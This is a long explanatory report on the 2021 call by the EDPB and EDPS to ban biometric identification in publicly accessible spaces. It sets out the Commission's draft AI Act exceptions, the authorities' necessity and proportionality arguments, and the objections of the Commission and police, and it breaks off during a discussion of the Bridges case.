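# The 2021 call by EU data protection authorities to ban biometric identification in public spaces

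## What did the Commission propose in April 2021, and who was asked to judge it?

In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), two bodies that advise the European Union on data protection, called for a general ban on AI that recognises people by their faces, voices, gait or other features in publicly accessible spaces. Two months earlier the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed a much narrower ban in its draft Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered only live identification by the police, with exceptions.

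### The technology and its terms

Remote biometric identification means identifying someone from a distance. A camera or microphone captures a face, a walk or a voice, and software compares it with a database of known people. The definition in the Commission's draft, reprinted in the AI-Regulation Chair's compilation *Facial Recognition* (2021), also requires that the operator not know beforehand whether the person will be there. It covers any technology and any bodily or behavioural trait, so it applies to gait recognition as well as facial recognition.

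The Commission then divided these systems by timing. Real-time systems capture, compare and identify without significant delay, as when cameras on a square check passers-by against a police list. The Commission didn't specify how long a "significant delay" is, but short delays still count as real time, so that nobody can avoid the rule by adding one. Post identification covers anything slower, where someone later searches existing footage from a security camera or a phone.

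One-to-one verification differs from identification, which picks one individual out of many. A passport gate, for example, only checks whether a traveller's face matches the photograph in their own passport. Kilian Gross, a Commission official, made this distinction in a slide presentation to national delegates, *AI Act proposal* (2021), and listed verification among the uses that the draft would permit without restriction.

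### The prohibition and its three exceptions

The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Article 5 listed the unacceptable uses in four prohibitions. Three were absolute, including the one on "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities. The fourth, Article 5(1)(d), on biometric identification, was weaker because it had exceptions and prohibited only the use of the systems, so companies could still make and sell them.

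Gross broke Article 5(1)(d) into five conditions, all of which had to hold. The system had to serve law enforcement, its purpose had to be identification, and it had to work at a distance, in real time, and in a publicly accessible space. The Commission defined a publicly accessible space broadly, as any physical place the public can enter, regardless of who owns it or whether entry requires a ticket. This includes streets, stations, shops and cinemas, but not homes, offices, factories or the internet. Law enforcement meant only preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, and Gross excluded national security and other police work from it.

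Where all five conditions held, the police could still use the technology if it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- **Victims.** The police could search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. Gross's example was a kidnapped child. In another set of slides, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, the European Commission read the exception as including trafficking victims and missing people where a crime could not be ruled out.
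- **Threats.** They could act to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. Gross imagined credible signs of an attack on a football match, with cameras switched on at strategic places some hours before kick-off. The European Commission's slides added vulnerable missing people in urgent need of medication.
- **Suspects.** They could detect, locate, identify or prosecute a suspect or perpetrator of any of the 32 kinds of offence on the list for the European Arrest Warrant, the system by which EU countries surrender suspects to one another. The offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. Here the example was a wanted murderer on the train from Madrid to Barcelona.

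The exception for suspects is by far the widest. The list of 32 offences includes terrorism, murder and rape, but also corruption, fraud, swindling, product piracy and the forgery of administrative documents. The three-year threshold refers to the heaviest sentence the law allows, not the one a given suspect is likely to get, so it excludes less than it seems to. The police also did not need to have issued an arrest warrant. The Commission conceded in the draft's preamble that live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" across the 32 offences, but it kept them all and left narrowing the list to national law.

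### Authorisation and national law

Each use needed prior permission from a court or an independent administrative authority. The police had to file a reasoned request, and the authority could grant it only if objective evidence or clear indications showed that the use was necessary and proportionate. It had to consider how serious and likely the harm would be without the system, and how the system would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also needed limits on time, place and the people sought. In a justified emergency, the police could switch the system on first and ask for permission during or after the use. Two people had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

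Police could have used these exceptions only in member states that passed detailed national rules allowing it. A state that passed none would have remained under the full prohibition, and a state could also have adopted a single exception or a shorter list of offences. Theodore Christakis and Mathias Becuywe described this as an attempt to "nationalise" the argument over a ban. Their report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (2021), records a workshop held five days after the draft appeared and attended by Commission officials, police officers, regulators and campaigners. Christakis and Becuywe also noted that the Commission had not defined "national law", a phrase that does not always require an act of parliament under the existing rules for police data. A government decree might be enough if it was clear and people could foresee how it would apply.

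An earlier draft, which POLITICO obtained and published a week before the official one, would have required the authority deciding on a police request to publish a summary of the plan, allow at least 15 working days for public comment, and inform the EDPB. Wording still in brackets would have allowed an objection within ten working days. The Commission dropped all these provisions. According to Christakis and Becuywe, the procedure was thought too burdensome and complicated, and workshop participants expected regular contact between national data protection authorities to keep decisions consistent.

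### What the draft left allowed

A use that failed any one of the five conditions fell outside the prohibition. The table lists the main cases, with examples mostly from Gross's slides and the workshop.

| Use | Example | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification by police in a publicly accessible space | Live check of all faces on a town square | Prohibited, with three exceptions |
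| Post identification by police | Search of footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg | Allowed as high-risk |
| Real-time identification by private companies | Supermarket cameras looking for known shoplifters | Allowed as high-risk |
| Real-time identification by public bodies outside law enforcement | Local council speeding up entry to a venue | Allowed as high-risk |
| Real-time identification in places closed to the public | Factory or office | Allowed as high-risk |
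| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Software that sorts people by age or ethnic origin | Allowed; users must inform the people exposed, except in some police uses |
| One-to-one verification | Passport gate | No restriction |

Under the draft, the Danish football club Brøndby could continue scanning faces outside its stadium, as it had since July 2019 to stop banned fans before they reached the entrance. To get the Danish data protection authority's approval, the club had accepted safeguards such as keeping the system off the internet.

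High-risk status would mainly affect manufacturers. An outside body would have to assess an identification system before it went on sale, unless the maker had fully applied official European standards, in which case the maker could do so itself. The system would have to log each period of use, the database it searched and the data behind every match. No one would have to decide whether a particular shop, club or police archive should be using the system. No court would have to approve its use, and the closed list of purposes would not apply.

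In its slides, the European Commission described some practices as outside the AI Act's scope and subject only to the existing law on police data. These included comparing faces with social media pictures, with the company Clearview as the example, and examining images stored on electronic devices.

### The law already in force

Two EU laws already restricted biometric data, and the Commission meant its draft to add to them. A use that the draft did not regulate could therefore still be illegal under those laws.

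The first is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data, which binds companies and most public bodies. Article 9 prohibits the processing of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, but lists ten exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent or a proportionate law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A French court had already applied the article to cameras in February 2020, when it ruled against a trial of facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools in the south of France. According to Christakis and Becuywe, the court found that the trial did not meet the GDPR's requirements for consent and that less intrusive means were available.

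Police and criminal justice authorities come under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead. Its Article 10 lets them process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. The authorising law is the weak point, since a national parliament can pass one.

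For real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, the draft would have replaced Article 10 of the directive with stricter rules. Police could no longer have relied on the directive's general grounds, and they would have needed national legislation because the draft itself gave them no authority. Some workshop participants thought the prohibition was less novel than it looked, because the directive already prohibited such processing in principle. Christakis and Becuywe answered that the draft ruled out certain uses entirely, such as identifying people at a protest, and created an authorisation procedure that EU law did not have. Both points seem right, but the additions applied only to the police. The draft put no new limit on when a shop or a stadium could identify people, which still depended on the GDPR and on how firmly national authorities enforced it.

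### The two authorities and their opinion

Those national authorities and the EDPS sit on the EDPB, which Andrea Jelinek chaired in 2021. The EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, also had a separate office that oversaw how the EU's institutions handled personal data and advised on EU legislation.

The Commission said it consulted the EDPB because the draft's restrictions on police use of real-time identification were based on the treaty article on the protection of personal data. Most of the draft was based on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The EDPB and the EDPS later criticised those same restrictions. The Commission sent its request on 22 April 2021, the day after it published the draft, under a provision of the data protection law for EU institutions that allows for joint opinions. The two authorities had eight weeks to respond. They adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021)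 on 18 June, and EDPB and EDPS (2021) announced it in a press release on 21 June.

The opinion was not binding, as SecurityWeek reported, and the two authorities called it a preliminary analysis. The decision lay with the European Parliament and the member states, who could adopt, amend or reject the proposal. If they adopted it, it would apply directly across the EU, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's note on the procedure. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, however, so their reading of what it permits carries weight whatever the AI Act says. Under the draft, the EDPS would also supervise AI in the EU's own institutions. Christakis and Becuywe expected that police requests for authorisation would most probably go to the national data protection authority if they did not go to a court.

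### From a moratorium to a ban

The idea of banning the technology had first appeared inside the Commission. An early draft of its White Paper on AI, which set out policy options, contained a temporary ban on the use of facial recognition in public spaces by both public and private users. infolaw's *Divergence from EU* quotes the draft as proposing "a definite period (eg three to five years)", during which the EU would work out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Biometric Update's *EU no longer considering facial recognition ban in public spaces* reported that the latest draft had dropped the ban by the end of January 2020. The Commission published the White Paper without it on 19 February.

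The Commission then invited comments until 14 June 2020. Of those who responded, 28% supported a general ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, and 29.2% wanted a specific EU guideline or law in place before anyone used it there. Another 15% would accept it in certain cases and under certain conditions, 4.5% asked for extra requirements to govern those conditions, and 6.2% saw no need for new rules. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures do not measure European opinion.

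Two weeks after the consultation closed, Wiewiórowski gave his view in the EDPS (2020) opinion on the White Paper. It supported a moratorium on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, including faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes. The moratorium would last until there had been a democratic debate and the EU and its member states had safeguards in place, including a comprehensive legal framework. The Commission had still not ruled out a ban in September 2020, according to Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn't completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*.

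Wiewiórowski objected on 23 April 2021, two days after the draft appeared without either a moratorium or a full ban. His statement welcomed the proposal as a whole and its approach of grading AI by risk. But he regretted that the Commission had not addressed his earlier calls for a moratorium, and he warned of a "deep and non-democratic intrusion" into private life. News outlets differed on what he was asking for. In *Facial recognition should be banned, EU privacy watchdog says* (2021), Reuters reported a demand for a ban, while GRC World Forums wrote of a temporary one. The statement supported both readings, since it called a ban necessary but also complained about the missing moratorium. He clearly wanted the stricter approach to apply to commercial and administrative uses as well as to the police, as the passages quoted in Tech Observer's *Facial recognition biggest threat to individuals'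 private lives, data protection and privacy* show. He also promised a comprehensive analysis of the draft. The Commission had requested one the day before.

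## What did the two authorities want banned, and why?

The promised analysis fills nine of the joint opinion's 82 paragraphs, under the heading "Prohibited uses of AI". The EDPB and EDPS complained that the Commission's prohibitions had so many conditions that they might be meaningless in practice. They also objected that the Commission had classed other intrusive systems as high-risk, which left those systems legal. They wanted to ban systems that affected human dignity, particularly those that compare data on a large scale and take in people who have given the police little or no cause to watch them.

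### The demands

The authorities' main demand was a general ban on all AI that performs "automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces". This included recognition of faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice, keystrokes and other biometric or behavioural signals. The ban was to apply "in any context", so it would have bound shops and local councils as well as the police, and covered recorded footage as well as live cameras. It had no exceptions, even for the cases of missing children and terrorist threats that the Commission had provided for. The authorities also made five related demands.

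| Use of AI | Commission's draft | What the authorities wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces | Live identification by police prohibited, with three exceptions | Ban in any context |
| Large-scale remote identification online | Not prohibited | Ban |
| Biometric categorisation by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination | Allowed, usually with a duty to inform people | Ban for public and private users |
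| Emotion recognition | Allowed, usually with a duty to inform people | Ban, except for specified health or research uses |
| Social scoring | Prohibited for public authorities | Ban for everyone |
| Police prediction of whether a person will offend or reoffend | Allowed as high-risk | Ban |

The authorities asked for the online ban for consistency, since the Commission had set out to list every use that should be prohibited. On social scoring, they pointed out that social media and cloud companies also hold vast amounts of personal data and could use it to score people. They thought it an affront to human dignity for a computer to classify someone by their future behaviour regardless of their free will, and they expected the decisions of police and judges to become subject to such predictions. Alongside biometric categorisation, they wanted to ban systems with no proven scientific validity,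 such as polygraphs. The exception for emotion recognition was meant for cases such as patients whose emotions matter to their care, and it required safeguards.

The two authorities asked for national data protection authorities to enforce the AI Act, for every supervisor to be fully independent, and for the planned European AI board to have more autonomy from the Commission.

### Scanning everyone to find a few

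To find one wanted man in a station, a facial recognition system has to examine everybody else there too. The software must turn each passing face into a template, a digital description of its features, before it can check the face against a list of wanted people. The authorities considered this a serious proportionality problem, because an operator would process the data of an indiscriminate number of people, such as passengers in airports and train stations, to identify only a few. They wrote that the Commission seemed to have forgotten that data protection law covers everyone in view of the camera, not only suspects.

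The EDPB considered any processing of biometric data a serious interference in itself, even if the police delete the template as soon as the search finds no match. It took this position in its *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology*, which it wrote for legislators and police forces and put out for consultation in May 2022. The EDPB argued that taking the fingerprints of everyone who walked to the subway or the bakery would be clearly disproportionate, and that a live face scan collects the same kind of data from the same people.

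As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people a day pass through a station where the police are looking for 20 people. In 30 days the cameras would make 3 million scans, or 150,000 for each person sought, though many would be of the same commuters. Even if all 20 wanted people came through every day, they would account for only 600 scans, or one in 5,000. These figures assume that the software never makes a mistake. The number of scans per person sought also depends on how long the cameras stay on, and would be 5,000 for a single day.

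Errors would cause a second kind of harm. The EDPB quoted the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which showed that an error rate of 0.01% could lead to hundreds of people being wrongly flagged in places that millions visit. At that rate, the station in the illustration would have ten false alarms a day and 300 in the month. The EDPB noted that real systems performed much worse, and added that false matches fall disproportionately on women and people of colour.

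The joint opinion's case against the technology doesn't depend on its accuracy. A more accurate system would reduce the 300 false alarms but still make 3 million scans. Xabier Lareo, who presented the EDPS's position at an industry workshop in November 2021, argued that questions of necessity and proportionality come before accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed*.

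### Notice and anonymity

People have rights over their data under EU law, but they can use them only if they know that someone is processing it. The authorities called remote identification "frictionless", meaning that the person being identified doesn't have to do anything, such as stop, touch a reader or look into a lens. They wrote that informing people properly and letting them exercise their rights in time to make a difference were still unsolved problems. They also saw difficulties with the legal basis, for example because a passer-by who doesn't know about a scan can't consent to it.

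Lareo pointed out that any one of many police forces might be operating a system in a given place, and that it would be unreasonable to expect every visitor to a city to check a particular website beforehand to learn which squares and stations were under surveillance. He thought these difficulties "most likely impossible to solve". That seems about right for a city centre, but too strong for a single entrance where people would see a large sign.

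The authorities also objected to the loss of anonymity. People in a crowd normally expect that strangers won't know who they are, and the authorities predicted that biometric identification would severely and irreversibly affect that expectation. They expected direct harm to freedom of expression, assembly, association and movement, because someone who can be identified at a demonstration may decide to stay at home. In the press release *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI*, Jelinek and Wiewiórowski said that remote biometric identification in public spaces "means the end of anonymity".

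The EDPB's 2022 guidelines added people whose work depends on confidential meetings. Cameras could reveal a journalist's source, or that someone had visited a criminal defence lawyer. The EDPB also pointed out that facial recognition is software that can run on existing cameras, so passers-by can't see whether it is switched on or what restrictions apply. Legal limits might therefore not reassure anyone, and a person deciding whether to join a protest has to base that decision on what the cameras might be doing.

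This is plausible, but the authorities cited no studies in the opinion of how many people change their behaviour, or by how much. In the press release they called for an immediate "precautionary approach", which would mean acting before such evidence existed.

### Delay, private cameras and the supply of suspects

The arguments so far would apply to almost any remote identification. The authorities also criticized the specific limits the Commission had set on its prohibition.

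The two authorities did not see why a delay should make identification less intrusive. They found the term "significant delay" unclear and pointed out that a mass identification system can identify thousands of people within a few hours. Their main example was a political protest. If the police can identify protesters from footage a week later, people have much the same reason to stay away as if the cameras had recognised them at the time.

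A later search can reveal even more. In its guidelines, the EDPB imagined police collecting thousands of videos and images from citizens, public transport and the media to investigate riots around a demonstration. Their software would make a template of every face, including those of peaceful demonstrators and passers-by. Officers could then compare the templates with one another to reconstruct where a person had been over several days and whom they had met. The EDPB judged this disproportionate, whether or not a national law allowed it.

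The authorities also objected that the draft ban applied only to law enforcement. They wrote that a private security company using the same system poses the same threats to private life and data protection, but did not elaborate. The comparison works better for the scan than for what follows it, since a supermarket processes a face in the same way as a police force but has no police powers of arrest. But the draft would not have required the supermarket to get anyone's approval. Lareo said the ban should also have covered the enforcement of COVID restrictions.

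Finally, the authorities argued that the exception for suspects would allow continuous use of the system, however carefully the law limited each operation, because the number of suspects would almost always be "high enough" to justify it. This seems a strong point against a list of 32 offences that included fraud and product piracy. In a large city the police will always be looking for someone suspected of a listed offence, and they can ask for a new authorisation when one ends, so the 30 days in the illustration could easily become a year.

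This point is weaker against the other two exceptions, since kidnapped children and imminent attacks are much rarer than suspects. The authorities did not discuss those cases separately, but Lareo did in his talk. He said that even the limited exceptions implied mass surveillance, presumably because the cameras have to scan the whole crowd to find one child. He also feared that once a city had installed the equipment for emergencies, the police would find other uses for it.

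### Necessity and proportionality

The authorities then had to turn these objections into a legal conclusion. Article 52(1) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lets governments limit a right only by law and only if the limit respects the essence of that right. The limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and must serve an aim the EU recognises or protect the rights of others. Fighting crime is such an aim, so the dispute is about the other conditions.

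The two authorities wrote that they "cannot discern how this type of practice would be able to meet" the requirements of necessity and proportionality. "This type of practice" seems to include scanning in public spaces, because the same passage sums up their objections to such scanning, and the EDPB explicitly applied the test to it a year later. Read alone, however, the sentence could refer just to online identification, the subject of the demand directly before it.

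The EDPB's example was a fairly restrained police operation. Officers compile a watchlist for an investigation and have intelligence that the people on it will be in a certain area, such as a shopping mall or a public square. They park a van there for a limited time and connect it to nearby cameras. When the software reports a possible match, officers in the van check it before colleagues on the street decide whether to approach anyone. The EDPB still found the operation disproportionate because it monitored every passer-by and treated everyone as a potential suspect. The police in this example did not need a court's permission, which the Commission's draft would have required. But that permission would not have changed how many people the cameras scanned, and the EDPB thought there were "no reliable means of restriction" for the technology.

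Jelinek and Wiewiórowski went further in their press statement, suggesting that live facial recognition interferes with rights so deeply that it "may call into question the essence" of them. If it does, no benefit to the police could justify it, since Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the essence of a right whatever the aim. In 2022, the EDPB saw a strong likelihood that the essence of rights would be affected, because the scanning takes place regardless of how a person has behaved, almost everyone affected is law-abiding, and most could go to court only afterwards.

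None of this amounts to a ruling. "Cannot discern" is a cautious phrase, and the opinion did not test the draft's three exceptions individually. The case law was not decisive either. The EDPB's guidelines state that European courts prohibit mass surveillance, and cite the European Court of Human Rights in S. and Marper v United Kingdom. According to the EDPB's own summary, however, that judgment concerned the indiscriminate retention of biometric data, and a system that deletes every non-matching template within a second raises a different question.

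Lareo also questioned whether the technology was necessary. He said that European police were already largely successful, citing the region's relatively low crime rate, and that a technology's possible benefits don't make it necessary. The second point is legally sound. The first is less convincing, because a low crime rate has little bearing on a particular kidnapping that the police can't solve by other means.

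### How much counts as recognition?

The authorities argued against identifying people at a distance, but their main demand, read literally, covers far more. It would also apply to someone who unlocks a phone with their face on a train and to a swimming pool that checks members' fingerprints at the turnstile, because both use automated recognition of a human feature in a publicly accessible space. It might even cover cameras that detect faces without identifying anyone.

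The opinion itself suggests that the authorities meant something narrower. They introduced the ban with the words "for all these reasons", after two paragraphs about remote biometric identification. They also asked for separate bans on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. If the main ban already covered every kind of recognition in public, these separate bans would have been redundant except in places like homes and offices.

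Jelinek and Wiewiórowski added to the confusion in their press statement by calling for a general ban on "facial recognition" in publicly accessible areas. That wording leaves out gait and voice recognition but could include unlocking a phone with your face on a train. Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces, Europe privacy regulators urge* (2021) mentioned only facial recognition in its headline but quoted the longer list in the text. SecurityWeek's *EU Data Watchdogs Want Ban on AI Facial Recognition* described a ban on using AI to identify people in public places, which is probably closest to what the authorities wanted.

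Lareo confirmed the narrower reading five months later. "It is not that we are opposing any or all types of biometrics," he told the workshop. He said he used biometric authentication on his own phone every day and was very happy with it, and that he could foresee lawful uses of biometric identification too. But he wanted a complete ban on remote biometrics in public spaces. He compared this to research on human embryos, some of which society considers undesirable whatever the potential benefits.

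Wiewiórowski (2023) took much the same position in *Towards the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a speech he gave that March at a conference organised by a member of the European Parliament. He objected to the use of remote biometric identification in public spaces, especially without clear notice, and called for a "blanket ban" there because he thought sufficient safeguards were impossible. He did not object to the technology itself, which he said was already in successful use and might find new applications. As a precedent for a ban, he cited the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that bans heritable editing of the human genome and that 29 countries had ratified.

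The EDPB's guidelines give the most detail on what it would accept. It considered passport gates necessary and proportionate if they had appropriate safeguards. Cameras that detect violence or unusual behaviour need not count as biometric systems if they don't aim to identify anyone, although data protection law still applies to them. The EDPB also thought the police could probably check a child who might have been abducted against a database of missing children, as a last resort and under a specific law.

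One of the EDPB's examples is hard to reconcile with a ban "in any context". A detective picks out a suspect in a serious crime from security camera footage, and a few forensic specialists compare that image with a police database of suspects and former convicts. The EDPB thought this could be lawful under a sufficiently precise national law, but the joint opinion appeared to rule out delayed identification of anyone filmed in a public place. The EDPB's definition of remote biometric identification may explain the difference. Unlike the Commission's, it required identification "in a continuous or ongoing manner". In the example, the detective selects one face by hand, and the software never searches the crowd.

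The EDPB repeated its call for a ban when it adopted the final guidelines in May 2023 (EDPB, 2023). According to *EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement Authorities*, the revisions mostly concerned human involvement, reliability and the presumption of innocence. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* nevertheless described the approach as softer than in 2021. That is fair for the range of banned uses, but the EDPB had hardly softened on live scanning. It had written in the consultation version that remote identification in public had no place in a democratic society.

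It remained unclear whether the ban should cover some cases, such as police body cameras with facial recognition. When someone asked about these at the 2021 workshop, Lareo said he had no fixed position. The answer depends on what "remote" means, since the officer may be standing right in front of the person being identified, and specialists could not agree on a definition. According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics community breaks down details of AI Act proposals in EAB workshop* (2022), the campaign group EDRi told another workshop the following year that remoteness meant a person's potential lack of awareness and control, with no reference to distance. The EDPS did not settle the matter in its final recommendations on the AI Act either. In October 2023 it returned to the broad wording and again called for a ban on "automated recognition of human features" (EDPS, 2023).

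## Why did the Commission and its supporters refuse a general ban?

In response to the joint opinion, the Commission took note of the call for a ban but stood by its draft, which it said limited these systems "to the strict minimum necessary", according to SecurityWeek. Anderson (2021), a member of the European Parliament from the right-wing ID group, put written questions to the Commission in *Data protection authorities call for a ban on the automated recognition*. Anderson asked how far it took the authorities' views into account, whether automated recognition interfered with fundamental rights, and whether the Commission aimed to ban it.

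The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had explained her reasoning more fully six weeks before the opinion came out, in a letter of 10 May 2021 to Patrick Breyer, another member of the Parliament. Von der Leyen (2021) agreed that unconditional use of remote identification could affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. She therefore mostly agreed with the authorities about the harm, but disagreed with them about whether legal conditions could contain it.

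### Campaigners and industry

Campaigners treated the opinion as a victory. Meyer (2021), in *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*, quoted Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, who called it "clear proof" that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was disproportionate. Her phrase overstates what a non-binding opinion can prove. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, agreed with the authorities that some of this surveillance could never comply with fundamental rights. Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who chaired the Parliament's internal market committee, welcomed the call and regretted that the Commission had not proposed a clear ban.

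EDRi was already collecting signatures for a ban through a European Citizens' Initiative. If it gathered a million, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission would have to meet the organisers and formally explain whether it would act. In *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines*, EDRi wrote that the Commission's prohibition had so many caveats that it could "scarcely be called a prohibition".

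The technology industry said little in the Commission's defence. Guido Lobrano of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Google and Facebook, told Meyer that his organisation shared the goal of protecting fundamental rights and hoped to discuss uses and harms with the two authorities. The Computer and Communications Industry Association did not comment on the opinion and referred to its April statement, which had warned against "unnecessary red tape". Some governments had been more direct. According to Christakis and Becuywe, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark told the Commission during the 2020 consultation that public security could justify facial recognition in public spaces under strict conditions.

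### Missing children and imminent attacks

Von der Leyen gave three examples of benefits: helping visually impaired people, finding missing children and acting against a specific and imminent terrorist threat. The Commission's draft did not prohibit helping visually impaired people, but the authorities' wording might have, because a ban "in any context" would cover an app that tells a blind person which friend is coming down the street.

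A missing child is the hardest case for the data protection authorities. The police would be looking for one face, probably for hours or days, and the child's life might depend on it. The cameras would still scan everybody else, as the authorities could reply, but that doesn't show that a few hours of scanning outweigh a child's life, and the joint opinion never compared the two.

Von der Leyen cited no case in which live identification had found a missing child or stopped an attack. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University London, looked for examples and described two in *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). In the first, a New York detective identified a man who had left two rice cookers in a subway station in 2019 and caused an evacuation. The rice cookers were harmless, and Gikay acknowledged that this was not live identification,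 since the detective compared a security camera image with police photographs. In the second, live cameras at a 2018 event in Wales picked out a man who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. This is closer to the Commission's exception, but nothing in Gikay's account suggests that the man was planning an attack when the cameras found him.

### Safeguards and existing law

The Commission relied heavily on its conditions for police use, such as prior authorisation and limits on time and place. Von der Leyen also expected high-quality data and testing to prevent discriminatory effects.

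Limits on time and place would reduce the number of people scanned. But the data protection authorities expected that there would be enough suspects to justify one operation after another, so the usefulness of these limits depended mainly on how narrow the permitted purposes were.

For shops, stadiums and other uses outside the prohibition, von der Leyen pointed to existing data protection law and wrote that the AI Act would not weaken it. Jakubowska replied that exceptions and loopholes in the existing rules had allowed biometric surveillance to spread in almost every EU country. EDRi also pointed out that the national data protection authorities, which enforce those rules, were now asking for more, though an enforcer may also ask for a simpler rule because it is short of staff.

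A case from the Netherlands shows how slowly the existing law can work. Dutch police introduced a facial recognition database in 2016, and in July 2021 they deleted 218,000 photographs they should not have included. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, reports that more than 2.65 million photographs remained at the end of 2021.

### Who decides how the police work

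At the workshop that Christakis and Becuywe recorded, participants discussed at length why the Commission had not proposed a ban. The organisers held it in association with Microsoft and under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. Officials from three Commission departments took part, so the discussion is a useful but not neutral guide to the thinking behind the draft.

Participants pointed to the division of powers in the EU. The member states have given the EU powers over data protection and fundamental rights, but kept national security, identity checks and most responsibility for public order and fighting crime. Several national police forces considered remote identification useful. Christakis and Becuywe thought the Commission would probably have found it difficult to treat the question purely as a data protection matter, because the answer would change how police worked in each country.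 Letting each state decide whether to use the exceptions avoided this conflict between EU and national powers.

As a legal objection to a ban, this would also count against the Commission's own draft, which barred national police from scanning a square for a shoplifter. It is hard to see why the EU would have the power to prohibit that but not to prohibit scanning the same square for an armed robber. The argument also doesn't apply to private companies, since a supermarket that looks for known shoplifters is not exercising a state's police powers. And if live identification violates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, as the authorities suspected, a national parliament can't vote to make it lawful.

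The argument is more convincing as a description of politics, because the member states had to approve the AI Act and some of them wanted to keep the technology. Accommodating them led to inconsistency, and workshop participants worried that countries would judge necessity and proportionality differently.

### Why bind the police more than companies?

Some governments thought even the Commission's draft went too far. When justice and interior ministers met in June 2021, several asked for a separate law on police use of AI, similar to the EU's separate directive on police data, but few others supported them. Evangelos Zarkadoulas, a doctoral student in law, attended the meeting and later wrote about it with Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a professor of data protection law.

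In *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas (2023) asked why the Commission appeared to trust private companies more than the police. They also argued that a complete ban on live identification would stop the police from using it to prevent terrorist attacks or find missing children. They were criticizing the stricter text that the European Parliament adopted in 2023, but the objection applies equally to the data protection authorities' proposal.

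Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas are right that the rules treat the police and companies inconsistently, but a legislator could fix that either by relaxing the rules for the police or by tightening them for companies, as the data protection authorities had asked. How much the police lose depends on how well live identification works, and Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas gave no figures for that.

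Their case is better for searches of recorded footage, which they called a long-standing and successful forensic tool. They opposed making the police wait for a judge's permission before a search, since a suspect might escape in the meantime. An emergency procedure like the one in the Commission's draft for live identification would meet much of this concern. According to Tracol, the Austrian police had used facial recognition on stored images 581 times and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven uses. He counted 16 member states whose police used such searches. A ban that covered recorded footage without exception would have ended at least some of this work, and the EDPB itself later seemed willing to allow part of it.

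### Regulating step by step

Instead of a ban, Gikay proposed "incremental" regulation, in which legislators adjust existing law as evidence of risk and actual harm emerges. He wanted national rules on who may go on a watchlist, and limits on where, when and in what circumstances the police may use live facial recognition. Governments could make these changes through secondary legislation or local policies, which are easier to revise than statutes. In a separate article about the EU's plans, Gikay (2023) argued that European legislators should learn from the British police, who had kept using the technology despite calls to stop from 61 members of the UK Parliament and 31 organisations.

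Brunel University's *Do not ban but regulate police use of live facial recognition* suggests restrictions on the police, including guidance against using the technology at protests and other political events. Such guidance would deal with one of the authorities' main worries and would hardly hinder ordinary criminal investigations.

Gikay's proposals on secrecy are much further from the authorities' position. He thought announcing the cameras could make them less effective, because wanted people would stay away. One of his options was therefore to limit open use mostly to deterrence and public safety, while the police relied mainly on covert surveillance, which a judge would have to approve in advance except in urgent cases. The authorities objected that people can't exercise their rights over a scan they don't know about. Judicial approval would give people some protection, but they still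 wouldn't know they had been scanned.

Waiting for evidence of harm also gives more weight to harms that are easy to count, such as wrongful arrests, than to those that usually leave no record, such as people deciding not to attend a demonstration. But a permanent ban would make it harder to find out whether tightly limited use works. Gikay's approach makes sense if legislators can still withdraw the technology once the police depend on it, which is far from certain.

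### What the courts decided

Two judgments are relevant to the authorities' claim that they could not see how such surveillance might be necessary and proportionate. Both applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's Charter and protects private life in Article 8.

Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition on a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the use unlawful because the police had too much discretion. Their rules did not properly limit who could go on a watchlist, which included a loose category of people the police wanted intelligence about. The rules also did not restrict where the cameras could go, for example to places where officers had reason to expect someone on the list.

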